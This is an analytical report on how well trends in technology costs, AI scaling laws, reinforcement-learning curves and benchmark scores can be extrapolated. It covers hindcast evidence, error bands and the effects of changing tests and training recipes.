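Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall. Most of the remaining 53 were chemicals, and the others included transistors, hard drives, solar modules, beer and DNA sequencing. For each technology, they started from every possible past year, fitted the model to the five yearly changes leading up to it, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Five changes are too few for a good forecast, but using a short window left more years to test on.

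Many of these forecasts share the same years, so their errors aren't independent. Farmer and Lafond simulated many data sets with the same number of technologies and years, and ran the same hindcasts on them to find out how much scatter to expect.

The real errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

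$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

Here *v*ₜ is a fresh shock and θ is the share of it that returns a year later. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly all lead times, and the pooled errors had about the right distribution. The original model, with θ = 0, clearly failed.

The good match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit the size of these same errors. Estimates from the individual technologies average only about 0.25, and their statistical test rejects 0.25. The gap suggests that carried-over shocks don't fully explain the errors, and that θ may be compensating for other faults in the model, such as not allowing for slopes that change.

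Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in a follow-up paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, that the extra noise term is there partly to raise the predicted errors to the observed level.

Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the fitting window from 4 changes to 16, so old data still helped. Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, although few series are long enough to test this. The choice of technologies may make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, using a test based on their full records, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had.

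The table shows how the correction changes the forecast limit, defined here as the lead time at which a one-standard-deviation error reaches a factor of two. The limits are this report's own calculations from Farmer and Lafond's estimates, using each technology's full history.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | *K* | Limit with θ = 0 | Limit with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 0.08 | 38 years | 25 years |
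| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 15 years | 9 years |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 7 years | 4 years |
| Hard drives | 44% | 0.32 | 4 years | 3 years |
| DRAM (memory chips) | 36% | 0.38 | 3 years | 2 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | under 1 year | under 1 year |

Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, *K* is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in logarithms, and this line accounts for 87% of the variation in *K*. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this relationship. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the technologies, halved about every ten months. METR's task-length trend doubles nearly three times as fast, so applying the relationship to it would mean extrapolating far beyond the range of the data.

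One real forecast can now be checked. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the model's median for 2023 was about $0.30, with a one-standard-deviation range of a factor of two either way (own calculation). Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 cost at $0.26. The forecast is in 2013 dollars and the 2023 cost is in 2020 dollars. Adjusting for inflation makes the miss slightly bigger, but still well inside the range. They also report that the method's forecasts of renewable costs have typically fallen within their 95% intervals. For solar at ten years, though, that interval extends about a factor of four either way, so landing inside it is not a demanding test.

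The errors also tend to be in the same direction. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Models based on past trends did better than experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The same unexpected development can affect several technologies in one sector, so a forecaster can't count on such errors averaging out.

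### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law ties cost to the date. Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, ties it to experience: each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a constant percentage. Lafond and colleagues wrote it in the same form as the random walk:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \omega(x_t - x_{t-1}) + \eta_t$$

where *x* is the logarithm of cumulative production, ω is the strength of the learning effect and η is the shock. For solar modules ω is about −0.38, so each doubling of production cuts the cost by 23%.

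Lafond and colleagues found in hindcasts on 51 technologies that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though they gave it the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had earlier tested six formulas on 62 technologies, and Wright's law ranked first with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the paper left it out of the final ranking.

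The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If log production rises by a constant *r* each year, Wright's law predicts a yearly cost change of ω*r*, which is also a constant drift. For solar, ω*r* is −0.1209 and the directly estimated drift is −0.1213. Adding up production over many years also smooths out fluctuations. If production grows by 10% a year, the yearly growth of cumulative production has only about 5% of the variance of the yearly growth of production itself (own calculation from the approximation by Lafond and colleagues). The data then contain very little that could separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

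Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when growth in production slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Moore's law gives a median solar electricity cost of $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible deployment scenarios. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider it an open question which law forecasts better.

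A scaling law, like Wright's law, ties progress to an input, while benchmark and task-length trends tie it to the date. As long as compute grows exponentially, past data can't show which kind of trend would predict progress better if that growth slowed.

### Why regression bands are often too narrow

Most people extend a trend by drawing the best-fitting straight line through all the points, which is what Nagy and colleagues did. An ordinary regression of this kind assumes

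$$y_t = \phi + \gamma t + u_t$$

where φ is the starting level, γ is the slope and *u*ₜ is a temporary deviation. A good year doesn't carry over into the next, because the series always returns to the line. The forecast also starts from the line instead of the latest point. Nagy and colleagues' solar forecast therefore begins with a sharp drop, since recent costs were above the long-run trend.

Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, compared the two approaches. If the regression model is right, the error variance at lead time *h* after *T* observations is approximately

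$$\sigma_u^2\left(1 + \frac{4}{T} + \frac{12h}{T^2} + \frac{12h^2}{T^3}\right)$$

With 20 observations, going from one step ahead to ten widens the regression band by only 16%, but makes the random-walk band 3.8 times as wide as it was at one step (own calculation).

If the data follow a random walk, the regression forecast is reasonably accurate at long range, where its mean squared error approaches 1.2 times that of the random-walk forecast. At short range it is much worse, because it doesn't start from the series' current value. The standard formula also understates the error in the slope by a factor of about √*T*. In simulations with 100 observations, the formula gave a standard error of 0.04 percentage points per period, while the estimated slopes actually varied by 0.51. A chart can therefore show a reasonable long-range forecast with an uncertainty band that is far too narrow.

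If the series does return to a fixed line, the random-walk band is too wide. Clements and Hendry tried both methods on British national income from 1870 to 1993 and found that the regression bands were generally too narrow and the random-walk bands too wide. The random walk was more accurate 25 and 50 years ahead, and the regression was more accurate 75 and 100 years ahead. Short series rarely contain enough information to choose between the models, so calculating both bands is worthwhile.

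Neither band covers every source of uncertainty. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* lists four: random noise, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process that produced the data will continue. Most published intervals cover only the noise. Farmer and Lafond's formula adds uncertainty in the parameters, and their pooled hindcasts capture some of the rest, because several of the 53 technologies changed slope. The hindcasts help with AI only if AI trends break about as often and as badly as the trends for those technologies.

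### Does the model suit AI records?

The 53 technologies include no AI systems, and AI frontier trends differ from cost data in several ways, of which irregular spacing is the easiest to handle. Costs are recorded once a year, while a new AI record might follow the last one by two weeks or eight months. A forecaster can read off the record at fixed dates, such as the end of each quarter, and apply the formula to those values. Doing so adds no information about the slope. For a history of *M* years and a forecast *h* years ahead, the error variance is *K*²(*h* + *h*²/*M*), with *K* measured per year, whatever the interval between readings (own derivation). The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope. OpenAI's steeper loss trend, for example, was about nine months old in November 2026. If only those nine months are relevant, the slope term is larger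 than the shock term in any forecast more than nine months ahead.

A running record also can't get worse, whereas the cost of solar modules sometimes rises. Suppose records arrive at random, four times a year on average, and each adds half a doubling on average, with exponentially distributed sizes. Growth then averages two doublings a year with a standard deviation of 1.4. A normal distribution with those values gives an 8% chance that the record will be lower after a year, which is impossible. With records arriving at this rate, there is also a 37% chance of no new record in a given quarter (own calculation). The formula is therefore unreliable over a few months but improves at lead times long enough to include many records. If labs release models on a fairly regular schedule, forecasts also tend to start too high the day after a release and too low the day before one.

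The correction for carried-over shocks is harder to transfer to AI. Farmer and Lafond point out that yearly averaging alone can produce this carry-over, and AI records are not averages. But they contain a lot of measurement error, as METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. An overestimate makes one step look too large and the next too small, so θ may well be negative. At long lead times, the correction multiplies the error variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 for θ = 0.63 but 0.2 for θ = −0.5. The first value therefore gives an error band about three times as wide as the second (own calculation). Borrowing 0.63 for an AI series would be a mistake without first running hindcasts on that series, which METR's task-length data allow.

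*Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) models the size of successive record improvements, first in the fastest completion times for video games and then on machine-learning benchmarks. The improvements tend to shrink over time. On the benchmarks, the model beat a forecast of no improvement, but that baseline is easy to beat when a series keeps improving, as the solar example shows. The model also implies that an improvement more than ten times the expected size happens at most once in fifty records. The benchmark data were too limited to rule out other patterns of decline, so they don't show whether a constant drift is a good assumption.

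Changing tests may be the most serious problem. A kilowatt-hour is the same every year, but television sets, which are also in Farmer and Lafond's data, improved so much that price per set is a poor measure of progress. AI developers and evaluators replace their tests far more often than television sets changed. The estimated slope depends only on the first and last points, so a test revision that affects only one of them changes the forecast. If new tests raise the latest score by half a doubling and leave the oldest one unchanged, the slope over a two-year history rises by a quarter of a doubling per year. A three-year forecast then rises by 1.25 doublings, or a factor of 2.4, without any change in the models (own calculation).

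## Scaling laws: distance measured in training compute

Changing tests can distort a trend over time, but a developer who fits a scaling law can score every model on the same text. The developer can also check the law by training a larger model instead of waiting years. The basic law is *L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A C*^(−α), where *L* is the model's loss and *C* is its training compute. The floor *L*∞ is above zero because no model can predict every next word of a text. *A* is the loss above that floor at a reference amount of compute, and α sets how quickly this excess shrinks as compute grows.

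This formula follows from a more detailed one, known as the Chinchilla formula after a 2022 model from DeepMind:

$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + \frac{P}{N^{a}} + \frac{Q}{D^{b}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *P*, *Q*, *a* and *b* are fitted constants. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model gets fewer tokens. With the best split between parameters and tokens, the excess loss is proportional to *C* raised to the power −*ab*/(*a* + *b*), as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small-Scale Experiments*. DeepMind's estimates of 0.34 for *a* and 0.28 for *b* make α about 0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the excess (own calculation). The short formula applies only to runs that are close to the best split. Developers who train a small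 model on unusually many tokens, so that it needs less compute to run afterwards, get a higher loss than *L*(*C*) for the same training compute.

### Two curves through the same pilot runs

Suppose a developer has three pilot runs and wants to predict the results of much larger ones. The table shows two invented curves (own calculation) that have almost the same values at the pilots but different floors. Compute is relative to the largest pilot.

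| Compute | Curve 1: 1.8 + 0.70 *C*^(−0.15) | Curve 2: 1.6 + 0.90 *C*^(−0.1245) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 (pilot) | 3.197 | 3.197 | 0.00 |
| 1/10 (pilot) | 2.789 | 2.799 | 0.01 |
| 1 (pilot) | 2.500 | 2.500 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.296 | 2.276 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2.151 | 2.107 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.048 | 1.981 | 0.07 |

It is hard to tell from the pilots which curve is right. The curves differ by only 0.01 at the middle pilot, and small changes in training can move the loss by more than that. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, trained a 151-million-parameter model four times, changing only two settings, and the final losses ranged from 2.952 to 2.983.

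Loss falls so slowly with compute that a difference of 0.07 in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Curve 1 predicts a loss of 2.048 at 1,000 times the compute of the largest pilot, while curve 2 reaches the same loss at about 270 times. To reach the loss that curve 1 predicts at 100 times, curve 2 requires 52 times (own calculation). A developer who picks the wrong curve could therefore misjudge the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two at 100 times the largest pilot, and by almost four at 1,000 times.

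The floor is hard to estimate because the losses in pilot runs are usually far above it. If the floor were zero, the loss would follow a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a higher floor bends that line only slightly. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several separate samples of 128 runs, on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimated floors varied widely. They conclude that such estimates aren't reliable until the loss begins to level off, which is when a developer has the least need to extrapolate.

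This uncertainty can change a decision. When Lourie and colleagues compared two ways of arranging the layers of a model, one was better at every size they tested. The fitted curves predicted that the other would eventually overtake it if each arrangement had its own floor, but not if both shared one. The forecast at large scale therefore depended on an assumption about the floor that couldn't be tested with the data.

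### How far loss forecasts have held

The largest public test of loss extrapolation comes from the Chinese AI company StepFun. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models using roughly 3 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They proposed a formula called Farseer, in which the benefit of extra training data depends on the size of the model, whereas in the Chinchilla formula it is the same at every size.

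Li and colleagues fitted the Farseer and Chinchilla formulas to smaller runs and used them to predict six points outside the fitted grid. The average error was 0.50% for Farseer and 2.68% for Chinchilla. One of the six points was a model with 25.1 billion parameters, which they describe as more than an order of magnitude beyond the largest scale in the fit. Farseer's error on that model was 0.47%.

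That distance seems to be overstated. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, repeated the test on the published data and found that the seven held-out runs they counted used only 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the runs in the fit, or 0.2 to 0.7 orders of magnitude more (own calculation). They confirmed that Farseer predicts loss more accurately than the Chinchilla formula, whose predictions were too high, but their results support accurate forecasts only for distances well under one order of magnitude.

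A small percentage error is also less impressive for loss than for most quantities, because loss changes so little as compute grows. On curve 1 above, predicting that loss would stay at the largest pilot's value would miss by about 2% at 1.7 times that pilot's compute and 7% at 5.4 times (own calculation). An average error of 0.50% is much better than that, but one of 2.68% may be only a modest improvement. At ten times the largest pilot's compute on the same curve, a 0.5% error in loss is equivalent to misjudging compute by 17%, and a 2.68% error to misjudging it by a factor of 2.4 (own calculation).

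Farseer's accuracy also depends on the data. Bryant and Liu fitted several formulas to five published sets of language-model runs, leaving out roughly the tenth of each set that used the most compute. They also fitted a new formula of their own, with an upper limit on the loss and a term for overfitting, where a model memorises its training data and does worse on new text. The table gives the typical error on the runs they left out, measured as the root-mean-square difference in the log of the loss, which is close to a percentage error.

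| Training runs | Chinchilla formula | Farseer | Bryant and Liu's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun's runs | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepMind's Chinchilla runs | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Models trained on unusually many tokens | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Models trained repeatedly on the same data | 9.3% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Models trained with an older learning-rate schedule | 9.8% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

Errors vary more between rows than between columns, so knowing how predictable a particular kind of training is helps a developer more than choosing the best formula. Even the best formula's errors are uncertain. In the third row, refitting it to resampled data gave errors from 0.5% to 9.1%.

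Bryant and Liu also recommend setting a forecast's error band from what is in effect a series of hindcasts. They sort the runs by compute, fit the formula to the 40% that used the least, and record its errors on the rest. They then repeat this, moving the cut up in steps of 5% until it passes 85%, and take the band from the collected errors. This is better than refitting the curve to resampled data, which shows how much the fit varies but not how far a new run might fall from the curve, and misses any error from choosing the wrong formula. The hindcast method still assumes that errors beyond the largest run will resemble those within the data.

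Xiao reports a case in which the resemblance broke down. He compared two training proposals by fitting a curve to five models of each, trained with up to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The first, which rescaled the training updates and changed several other settings, was better at small scale. Its loss departed from the predicted curve at around 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the second's did so at around 10²¹ FLOP. Xiao counts these as failures to extrapolate by factors of about 10 and 30, though these figures give ratios of 7.5 and 25.

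The curves captured the general trend but couldn't reliably show which proposal was better. They predicted that the second would overtake the first between 4 and 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, but it did so between 2 and 3 × 10²⁰, less than a thirteenth of the predicted compute (own calculation). Xiao couldn't explain why the first proposal lost its advantage. In a simpler case, he traced a similar reversal to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Keeping the learning rate fixed worked as well as lowering it for larger models until the models reached a certain width. Beyond that width, the fixed rate did increasingly worse, which no curve fitted only to narrower models could have revealed.

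Careful tuning makes such surprises less likely. Lourie and colleagues trained models of up to 34 million parameters with many randomly chosen settings. When they used the best of four settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 settings the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the loss of a model with 268 million parameters. They describe this extrapolation as an order of magnitude in model size. Because they increased the data along with the model, compute grew by a factor of about 62, or 1.8 orders of magnitude (own calculation).

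Small models need more tuning because they are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The tuning is practical at this scale, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But a law that holds from 4 million to 268 million parameters may not hold for the largest models, which have thousands of times as many.

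OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is still the most famous example of long extrapolation. According to Xiao, it showed accurate predictions across 1,000-fold and even 10,000-fold increases in training compute, but it is unclear which techniques and conditions made them possible. One success by one developer is not enough to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

### From loss to task scores

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but most people care more about whether the model can solve mathematics problems or write working code. To predict that, a forecaster must also estimate task scores from the predicted loss, which adds error to that already in the loss prediction.

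Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, settings or architecture. When they checked this on a few simple tasks, two architectures followed the same trend. But this doesn't guarantee that the trend can be extrapolated, and changing the training data breaks the link between loss and ability.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had found that a simple exponential curve could predict task performance from loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

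The 39% depends partly on how the studies were run, because the same task can look predictable in one study and not in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found clearly different trends in three. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore become predictable with more models or better tests. A forecaster still has to show that a task is predictable before relying on the curve.

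The relationship between loss and task performance also depends on the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible ending to a passage, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web pages. When they measured loss on computer code, one collection looked much better. On another task, CoQA, changing the text reversed which collection looked better. A claim that a certain loss corresponds to a certain ability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the text used to measure the loss.

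Scoring adds noise, especially when successes are rare. If a small model has a 1% chance of solving each of 128 problems and gets one attempt at each, there is a 28% chance that it solves none (own calculation). A score of zero is then weak evidence of how far the model is from being useful. Allowing many attempts at each problem makes rare successes easier to detect. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested a model on a puzzle called BoxNet. The model succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it solved 34% of the problems at least once.

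Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used repeated attempts in a hindcast. They took Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and included versions saved partway through training, so that compute covered about five orders of magnitude. Each model attempted 128 school-level word problems and 128 competition mathematics problems many times. The score was the chance of solving a problem at least once in *k* attempts, and the formula was

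$$-\ln(\text{pass rate}) = E_k + \frac{B_k}{C^{\alpha_k}}$$

with separate constants for each *k*. The logarithm lets the formula follow pass rates that start close to zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues then left out the largest model, trained with about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, and fitted the formula to models trained with less compute. They used the fit to predict the largest model's pass rate on the word problems, then repeated this as they raised the compute limit for models in the fit. For one attempt and for 100, predictions became reliable once the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the largest model's compute. For 10,000 attempts, they became reliable at about 1.5 orders of magnitude. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors grew and the constants became unstable.

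Within that distance, the error was about 10% for both one attempt and 100 attempts. This is an error in the logarithm of the pass rate. It would put the forecast between 3.7% and 6.7% if the true pass rate is 5%, and between 47% and 54% if it is 50% (own calculation). The relative errors were larger for 10,000 attempts, but a large error in the logarithm can be a small error in the pass rate. When a model solves 99% of problems, an error of 100% in the logarithm still means a forecast between 98% and 100% (own calculation).

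The most direct estimate of how far ahead task scores can be forecast is two orders of magnitude of training compute, but it comes from one model family and one target. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that Pythia was the only public family with enough saved versions over a wide enough range of compute. Repeating the hindcast with other targets would show how much the limit varies.

They also tried two other predictors. One separated compute into parameters and tokens, which fitted the existing models better but hardly improved the forecasts. The other was the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution. The constants in its formula were stable over about five orders of magnitude, but its forecasts were no better overall. It also needs the large model's probabilities, which a forecaster wouldn't have before training the model, just as somebody using Wright's law wouldn't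 know future production.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models score close to chance and larger ones suddenly do much better. If such jumps are common, developers can't tell from small models what large ones will be able to do. Researchers disagree about whether the jumps are real or come from the way tests are scored.

The case for scoring starts with a task that has many steps and gives a model credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent and each has the same chance of success, the chance of success on the whole task is that chance raised to the power of the number of steps (own calculation).

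| Success per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A model whose accuracy per step rises steadily from 90% to 99% seems to gain the ability to do 50-step tasks almost from nothing. Zhao and Ren likewise say that nonlinear scoring can produce apparent emergence. On this view, a forecaster should use a smoother measure, such as partial credit or the probability of the right answer, and the jump will disappear.

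Changing the score doesn't always remove the jump. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it did, but also others in which the improvement stayed "stubbornly emergent". A jump could also occur because a larger model learns a method that smaller models don't use. The curve for small models would then describe a different process, and no change of score would let a forecaster extend it to models that use the new method.

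Some jumps result from how the task is scored, while others have persisted despite attempts to remove them, and nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which kind a new task will have. For forecasting, it matters more whether anything measurable in small models changes before the jump. Running a small model on a task many times can reveal rare successes, as on BoxNet, but there is no such warning if the model fails in all of thousands of attempts.

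Even if all emergence came from how tasks are scored, long tasks would still be difficult to forecast, because users usually need the whole task done. If a forecaster predicts a success rate of 95% per step and the true rate is between 94% and 96%, the success rate on 50 steps is anywhere from 4.5% to 13% (own calculation). A smoother measure is easier to forecast, but most of the uncertainty returns when the forecaster converts it into the score people care about.

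Averaging many tasks has a similar drawback. The average is usually steadier than its parts because noise on different tasks partly cancels, which is one reason forecasters use combined indices when they extrapolate over calendar time. But somebody worried about a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks, needs a forecast of that ability, which can be badly wrong even when the forecast of the average is right.

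### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Developers can measure the compute this takes, so they can fit scaling laws to it as well. The quantity on the vertical axis is usually the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%, so a curve that levels off is a natural choice. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-curve:

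$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R*₀ is the score before this training, *R*max is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the rise is. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. In the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For a bigger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and extended it to 45,000. The later scores closely followed both predictions. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

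These forecasts are good, but they cover short distances, factors of 2 and 2.8 in training compute, or 0.3 and 0.45 orders of magnitude (own calculation). Khatri and colleagues mention that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A developer planning an increase of that size would go well beyond the distances tested here.

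The curves also helped compare training methods. Smaller batches of problems gave better scores early in training, but larger batches had a higher ceiling and eventually overtook them. Allowing longer answers also slowed early progress and raised the ceiling, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted this correctly. However, an S-curve can't predict a collapse, and some methods became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

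Khatri and colleagues mostly predicted scores on problems set aside from the training collection, which is easier than predicting scores on other tests. They found that with small batches, scores on the set-aside problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts on outside benchmarks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and a second on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps of each, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Forecasts for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable, and single benchmarks were less predictable than the average across benchmarks.

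They also compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. The two were often almost indistinguishable within the fitted range but diverged when extended. The mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off as the S-curve predicted. A developer could not have known beforehand which would happen, so would have had to report both forecasts.

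The gap between an S-curve and a straight line can become very large. In one example, the S-curve has a total possible gain of 40 percentage points and *B* equal to 1, and the line touches it at the midpoint. At twice the midpoint compute, the S-curve gives a gain of 26.7 points and the line gives 26.9, a difference too small for most tests to detect. At ten times the midpoint compute, the gains are 36 and 43 points, and at 100 times they are 40 and 66 (own calculation). A successful test at twice the compute is therefore weak evidence about what happens at ten times.

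### One recipe and the moving frontier

All these forecasts apply to a fixed recipe, meaning the training data, architecture, settings and method that the pilot runs share with the large run. Forecasting the best model in the industry is different, because developers keep changing their recipes.

Khatri and colleagues found that computing the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling on one reinforcement-learning recipe's score from 0.52 to 0.61. Because of this single change, a forecast from a perfect fit to the old recipe would have been nine percentage points below the new ceiling.

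Recipe changes tend to make scaling laws underestimate future performance, because a developer can usually go back to the old recipe and has little reason to adopt a new one unless it looks better. So a well-tested scaling law for today's recipe is closer to a cautious estimate of what the same developer could achieve with more compute than to a central forecast of the frontier. Xiao's reversals are a partial exception, since a developer may adopt a recipe that does better in small experiments and only later find that it is worse at scale.

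The estimate can also be too optimistic if developers can no longer use the old training recipe. Bryant and Liu point out that developers are starting to reuse training text as the supply of new text runs out. The Chinchilla formula doesn't distinguish between new and repeated tokens, and in their tests its error was more than 9% on models trained with repeated data. Their own formula implies that, with a fixed amount of text, enlarging a model beyond a certain size increases the loss. Developers who reach that point can't continue along the curve they fitted when new text was plentiful.

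Forecasting the frontier therefore also requires predicting at least how much compute developers will use, which could grow more slowly than in the past, and how quickly they will improve their recipes. The rate of recipe improvement can easily matter more than the floor. Suppose that frontier compute grows a hundredfold in about three years, and that better recipes have the same effect as multiplying compute by 2 to 5 each year. After three years, the recipes have the same effect as multiplying compute by 8 to 125. On curve 1, the predicted loss is then between 1.97 and 2.06, compared with 2.15 for an unchanged recipe (own calculation, with invented rates of improvement). That range is about twice as wide as the gap between curves 1 and 2 at 100 times the compute, even though the forecaster knows the scaling law exactly.

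Assuming steady improvement is itself generous, because OpenAI's loss plateaued for a long time after GPT-4 and has fallen much faster since early 2026. A scaling law fitted to GPT-4's recipe might have predicted the loss of a larger run of the same kind very well, but it could not have predicted how long the plateau would last.

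## Benchmark scores: ceilings, saturation and combined indices

A forecaster who extends a benchmark trend doesn't have to predict compute and recipes separately. But a score can't pass 100%, so a rising trend must eventually flatten, and anyone who extends it as a straight line assumes that the flattening will start after the forecast date.

### Percentages and log-odds

Most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Early models solve only a few of the easiest. Scores climb fastest when models reach the difficulty at which most of the tasks lie, and slow down when only the hardest are left. If the models improve steadily, the score follows an S-curve, which forecasters usually write as

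$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_{50})}}$$

Here *s* is the score as a fraction, *t*₅₀ is the date at which it reaches one half, and *k* sets the steepness. Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = k\,(t - t_{50})$$

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. The S-curve is a straight line on a log-odds axis.

When a model's score rises from 2% to 4%, its odds of solving a task roughly double, from one success per 49 failures to one per 24. Rises from 10% to 18.5%, from 50% to 67% and from 96% to 98% multiply the odds by the same factor, 2.04 (own calculation). If the odds grow at a steady rate, these four rises take equal time, although they add 2, 8.5, 17 and 2 percentage points. A straight line fitted to low scores will therefore underestimate progress, while one fitted to scores around 50% will soon overestimate it.

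Real tests often have a floor above zero and a ceiling below 100%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% in 2025 was therefore about 3 points below the ceiling. The log-odds for a score *s* become ln((*s* − *f*)/(*c* − *s*)), where *f* is the floor and *c* is the ceiling.

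### FrontierMath Tier 4 in hindsight

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, some of which can take experts weeks to solve. It launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, 48 of them private, and the highest score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months.

| Month | Record holder | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | 1 |
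| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 1 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 |

The first and last scores come from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the January score from longform.social's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026), and the others from Epoch AI.

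Scores based on only 48 problems are noisy. GPT-5 Pro solved six of them in each of two runs, but not the same six, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A score of six out of 48 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points (own calculation).

The test also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the models' token budget in November 2025 and fixes to two problems in January 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a much bigger revision on 12 June 2026, which corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven more. Bogaart and colleagues write that the ranking of models stayed similar but scores rose across the board. The jump from 38% to 88% therefore reflects both better models and corrections to the test.

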